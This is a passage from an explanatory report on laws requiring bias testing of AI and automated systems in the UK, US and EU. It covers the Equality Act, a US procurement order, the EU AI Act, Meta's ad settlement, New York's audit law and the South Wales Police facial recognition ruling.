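The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* that the Equality Act 2010 covers direct and indirect discrimination by automated systems as well as by people. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called the wider law on AI "patchy and confused". It said developers had too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, and asked for a dedicated AI law and regulator.

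A US executive order of July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideology that distorts answers. A model with hidden instructions to vary people's ethnicity, as Gemini had, could fail this requirement. A developer that makes its model give the same answer for identical CVs should be able to satisfy both the order and the EU AI Act.

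### Whether such duties change systems

There is no direct evidence yet of either general law's effects, because Colorado's testing duties never applied and the EU's haven't started. *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* (Riehle, 2026) describes a study published in January 2026, in which the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, sellers and users of high-risk systems, including hiring tools. Interviews can show how organisations are preparing, but not whether their systems treat groups more equally.

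The evidence from narrower duties is mixed. Meta's settlement, which set numerical targets and a deadline, led to a measurable change in who saw housing ads. New York's audit law, which sets no target, has produced few audits. Legal pressure seems to affect how much testing companies do, since two testing firms say lenders cut back on testing before the new federal credit rule took effect.

The UK's general duty to look for bias is older. Public bodies must consider how their policies affect equality, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty. The force had not done enough to find out whether its live facial recognition software was biased by race or sex, and the court did not accept the supplier's trade secrets as an excuse. The National Physical Laboratory tested live cameras in 2023. But the duty also applied to searches of the police database,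 where police chiefs dropped a correction for bias after a month.
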